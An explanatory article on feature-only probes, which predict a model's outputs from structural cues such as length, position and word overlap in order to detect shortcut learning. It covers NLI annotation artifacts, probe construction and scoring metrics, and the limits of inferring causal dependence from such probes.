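# Predicting a model's outputs from observable structure alone: feature-only probes as a test for shortcut learning

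## Shortcuts, gold labels and model outputs

A feature-only probe is a small statistical model for predicting a larger, trained model's answers from features such as the length or position of each test item, without using the item's content. Researchers use it to look for shortcut learning, in which a system reaches right answers through an incidental cue.

The standard illustration of a shortcut is Hans, a horse that appeared to read, spell and do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. Wilhelm von Osten, a German schoolteacher, showed him to crowds in the early 1900s. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans* that the horse was responding to his questioners' movements. Questioners bent forward to watch the hoof and then, without noticing, jerked their heads up very slightly when the taps reached the right number, which was when Hans stopped. When Hans had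 to read a number off a card, 98% of his responses were right if the questioner knew the number and 8% if nobody present did. In a test with large blinders, he got 89% right with the questioner in view and 6% with the questioner out of sight. Pfungst could also produce wrong answers at will. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with recorded correct answers, called gold labels. The model output is what the tested model returns for an item. It can be a hard decision (a choice of one class) or a score (a probability or a rating). A classifier that gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 on one item and 0.99 on another makes the same hard decision on both, but with very different scores. A shortcut is a cue that lets a model predict a benchmark's gold labels without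 using the ability the benchmark is meant to test.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars and moons as a toy example. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. When the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, accuracy does not reveal which of these rules a network has learned. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" only for the decision rule and call the cue a "shortcut feature", while later surveys use "shortcut" for both.

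### Four cues in natural language inference

Such cues are easy to see in natural language inference (NLI). A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely not true, or neutral if it might be true. To build SNLI, a large NLI benchmark, researchers gave crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. In the guidelines' example, the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", and the hypotheses are "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) examined the workers' hypotheses and found writing habits that revealed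 the labels.

Hypothesis length is one such shortcut. A neutral hypothesis has to add something that the premise leaves open, while an entailed one can simply drop detail. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (roughly, words), and 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Half of all hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments. The three labels are about equally common, so guessing is right about a third of the time, and a rule that uses only token count does better on both these short and long hypotheses.

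Word overlap is a rarer cue but a stronger one. Gururangan and colleagues report that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. With equally common labels, more than nine in ten such hypotheses are entailments. But counterexamples are easy to write. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the premise "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The actor encouraged the lawyer", which does not follow even though all its words are in the premise. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026), summarising earlier work by McCoy and colleagues, reports that high overlap led models to answer "entailment" regardless of the actual relation between the sentences.

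An NLI item is only two sentences in a fixed order, so a position cue has to be added artificially. Yuan and colleagues repeated a tautology such as "red is red" five times, before the premise in some items and after it in others. They spread the labels evenly over the groups, so the position of the padding did not predict the gold label. The padding could still affect the output. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy was 85.6% on the plain items and 67.4% on the padded ones. Position cues that do predict the label are easier to find in question answering, where the answer may be at the same sentence position in every training passage.

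*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) tested the effect of formatting on NLI by adding quotation marks around the hypothesis and a question mark after it, in prompt templates that contained an irrelevant sentence. The punctuation had a large effect on the results, though a three-billion-parameter version of T5 showed no significant difference.

This padding and punctuation are not shortcuts, since neither predicts the gold label. They would become shortcuts in a dataset where they correlated with the labels, for instance if workers ended only their entailed hypotheses with a full stop.

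A program can compute all four of these variables without reading the content. These and similar variables make up an item's observable structure. Overlap is the borderline case because the program has to compare words, though it does not matter which words match. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) lists other well-known cues, including writing style and lexical cues such as a "never" or "no" that makes models more likely to predict contradiction. These two are not part of observable structure, because a predictor needs the text itself to use them.

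### Three questions about structure

Suppose that hypothesis length turns out to predict something in NLI. What follows depends on what it predicts, and on whether anyone has intervened.

A gold-label audit tests whether structure predicts the gold labels. This is a property of the dataset, not of any particular model. Researchers train a simple predictor on the structural variables and the labels, then measure how far it beats guessing. A related method, the partial-input baseline, uses a model that gets the text with a necessary part missing. For example, Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier that labelled about 67% of SNLI correctly from the hypothesis alone.

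A feature-only probe uses the same structural variables but learns to predict one trained model's outputs, including its mistakes, instead of the gold labels. In *They Are Not the Same*, Pan, Xia and Chan (2026) fitted such probes to models that decide which remark in a conversation caused a speaker's emotion. The probes predicted many of the decisions from distance, turn position, word overlap and similar variables, without the dialogue's text. They add that this does not mean the models ignore the evidence.

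*Does the model depend on structure?* A model depends on a cue if changing only the cue would change the output. The direct test is to alter the cue and hold the content fixed. Researchers can also alter the content and hold the cue fixed, which tests whether the content matters at all. *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence* (Shao, 2026) did this on SNLI by shuffling premises among the items while keeping the hypotheses and labels in place. The accuracy of four language models fell by 26 to 37 percentage points. One of the four could get about 60% right from the hypothesis alone, so the hypotheses carry information about the labels, but the drop in accuracy shows that the models also use the premises.

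Each question can be answered from Pfungst's work on Hans. A questioner who knew the sum jerked at the right tap, so the jerk predicted the correct answer. It also predicted the horse's behaviour. When the jerk came too early or too late, Hans's answer was one tap short or one tap over. Pfungst had observers with stopwatches check that the jerk came before the horse drew back its hoof. It clearly did for two questioners, but the readings were messier for von Osten, whose movements were tiny. The evidence that Hans depended on the jerk came from the blinders and the deliberate 14.

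The three answers can differ. If a model gets every NLI item right, its outputs match the gold labels, so length predicts both equally well, whether or not the model uses length. A cue that never varies within a dataset, such as a single prompt format for all items, can't help any probe predict the model's outputs, but changing it may change many of them.

A model's higher accuracy on items that a feature-only probe gets right does not establish that the model relies on the same features. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into items that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and items that it got wrong. Three leading NLI models did far better on the first group (93.4% against 72.7% for the best of them), and they conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts in the hypothesis. That may well be true, but the items in the first group could also be easier for someone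 who reads both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues note that these items contain real inferences, such as the correct generalisation from "dog" to "animal".

### Probes outside and inside the network

In research on neural networks, "probe" more often means a classifier trained on a network's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes an input. Such a probe tests whether the activations contain some piece of information, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. It requires access to the inside of the model, whereas a feature-only probe requires only the test items and the model's outputs, so an outsider can run one on a commercial system.

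If a feature-only probe works, some simple rule over external variables would reproduce much of the model's behaviour. This doesn't show what the network computes internally, whereas a successful activation probe shows that the information it was trained to predict is present somewhere in the network.

Neither establishes causation. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026), which studies internal features that respond to particular emotions, notes that a feature's activation can correlate with an emotion without the feature contributing to the model's prediction. The study therefore estimated each feature's causal effect in a separate step.

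### The term and why the problem persists

Geirhos and colleagues presented shortcut learning as a new name for an old problem. Earlier work had described parts of it as dataset bias, learning under covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect, and psychologists who study animals speak of unintended cue learning. Geirhos and colleagues gave the example of a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and relied largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. They recommended testing simple baselines that lack the intended features, and they warned against crediting a model with a high-level ability where a shortcut would explain the result. A feature-only probe applies that advice to a model's outputs.

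The survey by Du and colleagues brought the term "shortcut learning" to language models, mainly those with under a billion parameters fine-tuned for a single task. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, covered larger models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. Du and colleagues report that smaller models are more prone to spurious patterns. But Song and colleagues report that scale does not help and that larger models often exploit shortcuts more, perhaps because they learn more from the examples in the prompt, including the shortcuts.

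The results of Yuan and colleagues don't fit either view neatly. With three worked examples in the prompt, the largest LLaMA 2 model got 100% of high-overlap pairs right when the answer was entailment and 3.6% when it was not, so it answered entailment for nearly every one. The smallest LLaMA 2 model got 66.5% and 75.3% right, and GPT-4 got 96.7% and 99.3%.

Those models are several generations old, and their NLI scores are not a reliable guide to how current models perform. But the conditions that produce shortcuts remain. Developers still train and test models on separate portions of the same dataset, and *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection, points out that an 80/20 split puts the same length cue in both portions. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) lists similar findings outside NLI, in fact checking, argument reasoning and multi-step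 questions.

Language models now also write test items, and these items contain cues of their own. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models writing multiple-choice questions favoured certain positions for the correct answer, B for the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models and B and C for Gemini. Position also affects models that grade answers. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models favoured the last option when judging, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in strong reward models, whose ratings are used to train other models.

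Shortcuts can also form while an agent learns to use tools. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning on questions with planted cues. When some factual questions in training carried a made-up web-index tag, the agent later ran many more needless searches on maths problems with that tag. The paper's measure of extra searching rose by 39.2 on GSM8K and by 19.9 on DeepMath, two sets of maths problems. When maths problems in training carried code-related tags instead, the agent wrote almost no needless code on one set of factual questions and modestly more on another. Both training sets had the same imbalance between tagged and untagged items, so an audit of that imbalance would have flagged them equally and missed the difference in the agents' behaviour.

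## How a feature-only probe is built and scored

To build a feature-only probe, the researcher first makes a table with one row per test item, recording the model's output and a few structural variables. Fitting the probe then takes a few lines of code. Most of the mistakes that spoil a result happen earlier, when the researcher chooses the columns and decides how to split the rows.

### Outputs and features

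The first step is to run the trained model on all the items, with the same prompt and settings, and save its hard decisions and any scores. If the model samples its answers at random, part of the output is noise that no probe can predict, so it helps to switch sampling off or average several runs. The items should also be new to the model. A model that has memorised the gold labels of its training items will return those labels, and a probe fitted to them is in effect a gold-label audit.

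A probe's result applies to one trained model. Pan and colleagues trained each of their emotion-cause models three times from different random starting points, and the probe results varied four times as much across copies of one design as across copies of another.

Suppose a model reads a 20-turn conversation and has to decide whether turn 9 caused the emotion in turn 12. Turn 9 is "They said the flight was on time" and turn 12 is "The flight is late again". To define the features, let *i* be the position of the emotional turn, *j* the position of the candidate cause and *n* the number of turns.

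| Feature | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | *i* − *j* | 12 − 9 = 3 |
| Relative position | *j* / *n* | 9 / 20 = 0.45 |
| Length bucket | how many of the cut-points 5, 10 and 20 the candidate's word count exceeds | 7 words exceeds one cut-point, so bucket 1 |
| Word overlap | distinct words in both turns / distinct words in either turn | 2 / 10 = 0.2 |

Other versions are just as defensible, such as dividing the number of shared words by the number of words in the candidate. This gives 2/7 here, and 1 for the NLI hypotheses that consist entirely of premise words. Buckets lose some detail, but they let a simple probe fit a nonlinear relationship, such as when a model mostly picks medium-length turns. Any cut-points derived from the data should use the training portion only. *Cross-validation*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, gives the same advice for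 any preprocessing step.

The researcher then removes the text, so that the probe receives only these numbers.

### Columns that let content or labels back in

Some variables that look structural carry information about content. Pan and colleagues' feature list also includes the emotion tags for both turns. Annotators assigned those tags after following the conversation, so each tag is a one-word summary of content. A probe that uses them measures how well structure plus that summary predicts the model's outputs. Refitting the probe without the tags would show how much of the result they account for.

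Word counts are harder to classify as structure because they capture part of the content. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, tried to predict the gold labels of 19 benchmarks from counts of single words and adjacent word pairs. A predictor with only these counts can't use grammar to tell what a "not" negates, so it surely lacks the legal or causal reasoning that some of those benchmarks test. But in a test of whether reviews are positive, the word "terrible" is legitimate evidence, not a shortcut. If a probe built on word counts succeeds, it therefore shows that shallow text features predict the outputs, which is a weaker finding than showing that structure alone predicts them.

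Pacchiardi and colleagues also tried a set of readability and vocabulary-diversity measures, which did best in validation on nine of the 19 benchmarks. One of these measures, the Flesch Reading Ease score, depends only on sentence length and syllable counts, so it is much closer to structure.

Features can also leak the gold label. Computing "distance from the nearest true cause", for example, requires the answer key. If the tested model is usually right, this feature gives the probe most of the model's answers. When Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) built the Test-set Stress-Test, a method for gold-label audits, in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, they excluded every feature that used the held-out question's own answer to look something up. They allowed averages over the gold answers in the training portion, such as the typical size of a kind of object. To check for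 leaks, they shuffle the gold labels of the held-out items and recompute the features. If any value changes, the feature leaks. Someone probing a model's outputs should run the same check with the stored outputs.

Such mistakes are common outside AI research too. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) found 17 fields in which reviewers had caught leakage, affecting 329 papers. Every civil war prediction paper they checked that claimed complex models greatly outperformed logistic regression failed to reproduce because of leakage.

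### Fitting the probe and splitting the items

For yes/no decisions, the usual probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds the results up and converts the total into a probability:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

A coefficient of −0.5 on distance means that each extra turn multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 0.61. When the outputs are scores, linear regression does the same job. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, can also pick up thresholds and combinations, such as when high overlap makes a "yes" more likely only at short distances. It's worth fitting both kinds, because if the forest predicts much better, the relationship involves more than a weighted sum. Either way, the result is a lower bound on how well the features can predict the outputs, since a stronger predictor or a better set of features might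 recover more.

The probe has to predict the model's outputs on items it was not trained on. In *k*-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the items into *k* parts called folds (typically five or ten), trains the probe on all but one fold, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats until every fold has been used for testing.

Random folds can leak information from training to test data when many items come from one document. In the emotion-cause data, each stretch of conversation yields about 200 candidate pairs on average. If a researcher assigns pairs to folds at random, nearly every conversation ends up in both training and test data. A random forest could then identify a conversation from its length and metadata and predict the model's usual output for it. Grouped cross-validation avoids this by keeping all the items from one document in the same fold.

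Scores can differ substantially between random and grouped folds. Brown and colleagues trained a random forest to predict the answers to questions about videos. It scored 43.0 with random folds and 38.8 when all the questions about one scene stayed together. Since a baseline that uses answer frequencies scores 34.0, grouping removed nearly half of the forest's advantage. On an image benchmark, grouping by image barely changed the score (56.1 against 55.7). Researchers should group by whatever they claim the probe generalizes to, such as new documents or new question templates.

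Plain cross-validation can leave rare answers out of some test sets. The scikit-learn guide gives an example with 50 items sorted by class, five of them in the rare class. Three plain folds leave two test sets with no rare items, which makes some measures impossible to compute. Stratified folds keep the class proportions roughly equal, and a grouped version exists. The guide also warns against treating a score from the pooled predictions of all folds as a measure of generalisation, because the predictions come from different fitted models. Scoring each fold separately and averaging the scores is safer.

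Reporting the best of several feature sets also inflates the result. Pacchiardi and colleagues avoided this by choosing among their thirteen sets on validation data and reporting scores on separate test data.

### Accuracy, AUC and the base rate

The researcher converts the probe's probability into a predicted decision using a cut-off, usually 0.5. Accuracy is the share of held-out items on which this predicted decision matches the model's.

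AUC (area under the curve) needs no cut-off. It is the probability that the probe gives a higher number to a randomly chosen "yes" item than to a randomly chosen "no" item, where "yes" and "no" are the model's answers. Ties count as half. A probe with no information gets 0.5, and one that ranks every "yes" above every "no" gets 1.

Here is an invented example with ten items.

| Item | Probe's P(yes) | Model's decision | Probe right at cut-off 0.5? |
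|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | yes | right |
| B | 0.80 | no | wrong |
| C | 0.70 | yes | right |
| D | 0.60 | no | wrong |
| E | 0.55 | no | wrong |
| F | 0.40 | no | right |
| G | 0.30 | no | right |
| H | 0.25 | no | right |
| I | 0.20 | no | right |
| J | 0.10 | no | right |

The probe is right on seven items out of ten, so its accuracy is 70%. For the AUC, there are two "yes" items and eight "no" items, which makes 16 pairs. Item A ranks above all eight "no" items. Item C ranks above seven of them, all except B. The probe therefore ranks 15 of the 16 pairs correctly, an AUC of 0.94.

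The probe's ranking is nearly perfect, but its accuracy is no better than that of a rule that always predicts "no". That rule scores 80% because the model answered "no" eight times out of ten. Moving the probe's cut-off to 0.65 raises its accuracy to 90% but leaves the AUC unchanged, because the order stays the same.

Accuracy can be misleading when a model gives one answer much more often than the other. If the model answers "no" on 85% of items, always guessing "no" scores 85%. A probe with 80% accuracy does worse than that, so only its AUC of, say, 0.85 shows that its features help predict the model's answers. This combination is normal because researchers often give the rare class extra weight in training to keep the probe from always predicting "no", and the probe then predicts "yes" more often than the model does.

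The results of Pan and colleagues closely resemble this case. Their probes match between 79% and 80% of the models' decisions, with AUCs between 0.833 and 0.855, in a dataset where 85% of the pairs are labeled non-pair. The relevant base rate is how often the models themselves answer "non-pair", which can differ from the label's share. If that rate is near 85%, the probes' accuracies are uninformative. The models' own accuracies have the same problem. The best model by the paper's main measure labels 82.2% of the test pairs correctly, while answering "non-pair" every time would get 84.7%.

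Cohen's kappa, which Pacchiardi and colleagues used because their benchmarks had different numbers of answer options, corrects accuracy for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, the probe predicts "yes" on 50% of items and the model answers "yes" on 20%. If their answers were independent, they would agree on 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 50% of items. They actually agree on 70%, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Always predicting "no" gives a kappa of 0, despite its 80% accuracy. Kappa still depends on the cut-off.

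AUC can also mislead when "yes" is rare. At the usual cut-off, the probe marks five items "yes" and is wrong on three of them, even though its AUC is 0.94. A high AUC means that the features carry a lot of information about the model's decisions, but a rule based on them may not reproduce those decisions item by item.

### Predicting scores

Two other measures apply when the probe predicts the model's score. R² compares the probe's squared errors with those of a constant guess at the average score:

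R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the probe) / (sum of squared errors of the average)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than the average. On held-out items it can be negative.

Spearman correlation (ρ) uses only the order of the items. The researcher ranks the items once by the model's score and once by the probe's prediction, then computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. ρ runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). With no ties and *n* items, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks.

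A probe can have a high AUC for a model's decisions but a low R² for its scores. Suppose a model gives four items a score of 0.0, four a score of 0.4 and two a score of 0.5, and answers "yes" when the score is at least 0.5. The probe's only feature is whether an item's distance is zero, which is true of just the two "yes" items. The probe can therefore separate the decisions perfectly, and its AUC is 1. Its best predictions for the scores are the group averages, which are 0.5 for the two "yes" items and 0.2 for the other eight, so it explains none of the difference between 0.0 and 0.4. Its squared errors sum to 0.32, against 0.464 for always guessing the overall mean, which gives an R² of 0.31. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual scores is 0.75.

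The decision depends only on which side of the cut-off a score falls, whereas R² also depends on how scores vary within each side. For the text-only model of Pan and colleagues, the probe predicted decisions with an AUC of 0.855, and scores with an R² of 0.28 and a Spearman correlation of 0.55. So structure predicted which pairs the model would accept far better than how confident it would be in each.

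A curved relationship can also lower R² while leaving the order intact. If a model's probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, a straight-line probe will miss many of them by a wide margin even where it ranks them well. Converting the probabilities to log-odds before fitting may help. The conversion preserves order, so it doesn't change the Spearman correlation of a given set of predictions.

### Null and reference probes

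To judge whether an AUC of 0.85 is surprising, the researcher compares it with what other explanations would produce. The easiest comparison is a shuffled-output null. The researcher shuffles the stored outputs among the items, refits and rescores the probe, and repeats this at least a hundred times. The p-value is the share of shuffled runs that score at least as well as the real one.

According to the scikit-learn documentation, the permutation test gives low p-values even when the data has only weak structure, because the shuffled data has none. With tens of thousands of items, an AUC of 0.53 could easily produce one. The test also doesn't catch leaked features, because shuffling the outputs breaks their link to those features as well as every real relationship.

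For grouped data, scikit-learn's *permutation_test_score* can restrict shuffling to items in the same group. If each document is a group, it keeps its own share of "yes" answers, so the shuffled AUCs may be well above 0.5. The gap between them and the real AUC shows how well the features distinguish items within a document. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), a study of language models that grade answers, reports a shuffled-label control alongside a predictor that uses only nine surface variables, though this predictor predicts the human preference label rather than the grader's verdict.

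The second comparison trains the same type of predictor on the gold labels, using the same features and folds. It shows whether structure predicts the model's outputs better or worse than it predicts the right answers. This matters because an accurate model's outputs will reflect any regularities in the labels.

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) uses this pairing to audit risk scores, such as a Chicago Police score for a person's chance of being involved in a shooting. It trains one transparent model to predict the score and a second, of the same type and on the same data, to predict the actual outcome. The Chicago data had 16 features, and the police said their score used only eight of them. The model of the score gave no weight to the other eight, which included race and sex, but the model of the outcomes did. So those features carried information about the outcome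 that the police score didn't use, and an audit based only on gold labels would have wrongly suggested that the score relied on them.

That clean result depended on having the eight features the score used. In a feature-only probe, a structural variable can get weight just by correlating with content the model uses.

The last comparison adds the gold label to the probe's features and measures the gain. For the text-only model of Pan and colleagues, the AUC rose from 0.855 to 0.858 and R² from 0.282 to 0.304. The gold label therefore added very little to the structural variables' ability to predict the model's outputs. This could be because the structural variables already carry most of the label's information, or because the model is often wrong, which makes the label a weak predictor of its answers. A third fit, with the gold label as the only feature, would help distinguish these explanations.

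### Surrogate models and fidelity

Feature-only probes belong to an older family of surrogate models, which are simple models trained to imitate a complicated one. A well-known early example is TREPAN, an algorithm that Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* uses to turn a neural network into a readable decision tree. TREPAN treats the network as a black box and trains the tree on the network's classifications of both the training examples and new examples generated as the tree grows. It considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing each split, and always expands the part of the tree where agreement with the network has the most room to improve.

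Craven and Shavlik use *fidelity* for the share of test examples on which the tree and the network agree, and distinguish it from the tree's accuracy, the share on which the tree is correct. For a feature-only probe that predicts hard decisions, fidelity equals the probe accuracy defined earlier. Their trees' fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% across four datasets. It was lowest on a task of recognising promoters, stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The tree was correct on 87.6% of examples in that task, so it agreed with the true labels slightly more often than with the network. The base-rate trap also applies to fidelity, since a tree that always gives the network's most common answer can have high fidelity.

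For scores, Tan and colleagues report fidelity as root-mean-square error, the typical size of an error in the score's own units. R² is 1 minus the ratio of this error squared to the variance of the scores. For example, an error of 2 points on scores with a standard deviation of 2.5 gives an R² of 0.36.

Tan and colleagues got an error of about 2 points for COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. A linear model, two additive models and a random forest all did about equally badly. Adding 3,000 more people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, which suggests that the models lacked features rather than data. Tan and colleagues also devised a test for missing features. If the black box uses a feature that the auditor lacks, and that feature helps to predict the outcome, then the model that imitates the score and the model that predicts the outcome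 should tend to go wrong on the same people. The correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores.

The same test should work on a feature-only probe, but a positive result would mean something different. The COMPAS auditor wanted every relevant feature and suspected that some were missing. A feature-only probe always leaves out the content, so if the outputs and the gold labels both depend on it, a probe that predicts the outputs and one that predicts the gold labels should fail on the same items.

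The two methods also have different aims. TREPAN's tree gets the same inputs as the network, so low fidelity means the imitation has failed. A feature-only probe is given deliberately limited inputs, and the result of interest is how much fidelity it achieves with them. The probe also needs less access, because TREPAN must be able to query the network.

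## What prediction from structure can and cannot imply in principle

A shortcut is only one of several reasons a model's outputs can be predictable from structure. A small invented benchmark can separate these reasons exactly.

The benchmark has 1,000 yes/no items, half with the gold label "yes". Each item is either short or long. The cue S predicts "yes" for short items and "no" for long ones, and it matches the gold label Y on 80% of items (400 short "yes" items and 400 long "no" items). It is wrong on the other 200 (100 long "yes" items and 100 short "no" items). Here is how four models do.

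| Model | How it answers | Accuracy | AUC, all items | AUC, items with the same gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always gives Y | 100% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B | gives Y, with 10% random errors | 90% | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| C | copies S | 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D | copies S on a random half of items, gives Y on the rest | 90% | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The fourth column measures recoverability, which is how well a feature-only probe predicts the model's outputs on new items. The probe's only input is S, so its best ranking puts short items above long ones. For A, 80% of the "yes" answers are on short items and 80% of the "no" answers are on long ones. A randomly chosen "yes" item therefore ranks above a randomly chosen "no" item with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and ties with it with probability 0.32. That gives an AUC of 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80.

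All four models answer "yes" half the time, so the AUC is the share of items on which the answer agrees with S. B agrees with S on 720 of the 800 items that fit the cue and on 20 of the 200 that don't, so its AUC is 0.74. D agrees with S on all 500 items where it copies the cue and on 400 of the other 500, so its AUC is 0.90.

Model A answers every item correctly and ignores length, but the probe still scores 0.80, the same as a gold-label audit. The baseline is therefore 0.80 rather than 0.5. If a model's errors are unrelated to S among items with the same gold label, as B's are, S can't predict its outputs better than it predicts the gold labels. So when a probe clearly beats the audit, as it does for C and D, the model's errors are related to S in a way that the gold labels don't explain.

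A probe that does worse than the audit proves much less. A model that copied S with 30% random errors would have an AUC of 0.70, lower than A's, even though it used only the cue.

The cue's 80% agreement with the labels doesn't determine which of these models a trained network will resemble, either. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) argues that a model's reliance on a feature also depends on the feature's availability, or how easily the model can extract and use it. It found that nonlinear models are more prone to shortcuts than linear ones, and that depth increases this tendency.

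### Holding the gold label fixed

Conditional recoverability is recoverability among items that share a gold label. The researcher fits and scores the probe separately on the "yes" items and the "no" items, then averages the two scores.

B's errors fall equally on short and long items, so S does not help predict B's answers within each label, and the AUC is 0.50. C's answers still follow S perfectly. Of the 500 items with the gold label "yes", D answers "yes" to all 400 short ones and, on average, to 50 of the 100 long ones. All 50 of its "no" answers are on long items, while 400 of its 450 "yes" answers are on short items and the other 50 are on long items, where they tie with the "no" answers. The AUC is (400 + 25) / 450, or about 0.94. For A, the AUC is strictly undefined, because A gives the same answer to every item with a given label. The table shows 0.50 because S has nothing left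 to predict.

B and D are equally accurate, so only the breakdown by label shows that D's mistakes follow the cue.

The same comparison works in bits, using mutual information, which *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) describes as how much one can learn about one variable by observing another. Plain recoverability corresponds to

I(output; S) = H(output) − H(output | S)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Conditional recoverability corresponds to I(output; S | Y), the same quantity once Y is known.

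| Model | I(output; S) | I(output; S given Y) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28 bits | 0 |
| B | 0.17 bits | 0 |
| C | 1.00 bit | 0.72 bits |
| D | 0.53 bits | 0.27 bits |

C's figure drops to 0.72 because the gold label already reveals part of S.

Adding the gold label to a probe, as Pan and colleagues did, instead measures how much information the label adds about the output once structure is known, I(output; Y | S). This is 0.72 bits for A and zero for C.

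*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (Spisak, 2021) turned conditional recoverability into a significance test for biomedical models. The test works like the shuffled-output null, except that it shuffles the cue S instead of the outputs and preserves the cue's estimated relationship with the label. With yes/no labels, a simple version shuffles S among items with the same gold label.

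Spisak applied the test to a model that predicts fluid intelligence from brain scans. Scanning batch explained 3.2% of the variance in actual scores but 7.1% of the variance in predictions, and the test gave p < 0.0001. In simulations with 1,000 cases, the test nearly always detected a confounder that contributed about 4% of the variance in the predictions. All such tests make assumptions, and this one needs a good model of how the cue relates to the label. Spisak shows that a common alternative, partial Spearman correlation, gives false positives even when the data are only slightly non-normal.

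### Harder items can look like a shortcut

A model that ignores the confounder can still produce a significant result, which Spisak reads as a sign that the confounder biases the model. Suppose model E uses only content and ignores length. It gets all 800 items that fit the cue right but fails on half of the 200 that go against it, because those items are harder. This could easily happen if, say, writers need more intricate wording to make a long item whose answer is "yes".

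On these 200 items S is the opposite of Y, so whenever E gets one wrong, its answer is S. E gives Y half the time and S half the time, just as D does. On the other 800, both models always give Y. E and D therefore have the same accuracy, AUCs and mutual information, and no statistic computed from S, Y and the outputs can distinguish them, however much data there is.

Discarding items to balance the data doesn't help distinguish model D from model E. If a researcher keeps the 200 items that go against the cue and 200 that fit it, S no longer predicts Y and the AUC for model A falls to 0.50, but the AUCs for D and E both fall to 0.75.

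Fairness researchers faced the same problem when testing whether a score discriminates. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) constructed two scenarios with the same joint distribution of label, group and score. In one, the score adds group membership to a feature such as driving record. In the other, the score is a feature such as income, which differs between groups and directly affects the outcome. Seeing the underlying features helps little without causal assumptions, because the income variable can equal the sum of the group and driving-record variables. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) proves a similar impossibility result for auditors who also see the features.

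Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for almost all causal models, observational data don't determine what an intervention would do (cited in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, 2026).

An intervention separates D from E. Suppose the researcher pads every short item and trims every long one without changing the question, so that S flips on every item. If D copies the cue on the same 500 items both times, its answers to those items change. E's answers don't change, because each item is as hard as before. A measure of difficulty, such as how often people get each item wrong, could also help, but only if it captured everything that makes the items hard for the model.

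Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, do both steps on text classifiers. They first take items where a cue is present but the gold label contradicts it, and check whether the classifier still predicts the cue's usual label more often than it does when the cue is absent. Both D and E would fail this check, since they answer "yes" to half of the short "no" items but to only 10% of long items. Ravuru and Srivastava say the check doesn't establish causality, and they then edit the cue out. Of ten cues that predicted the labels of MNLI, a large NLI benchmark, the edits confirmed nine for the BERT model and six for RoBERTa.

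There is good evidence that the difficulty problem occurs in practice. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) trained models on MNLI and tested them on two sets of high-overlap pairs, in which most or all of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. One set came from MNLI and the other from HANS, a challenge set built to detect models that rely on overlap.

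| Model | Test items | Accuracy when entailed | Accuracy when not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | HANS | 99.2% | 12.9% |
| BERT-base | MNLI, high overlap | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | HANS | 99.9% | 56.2% |
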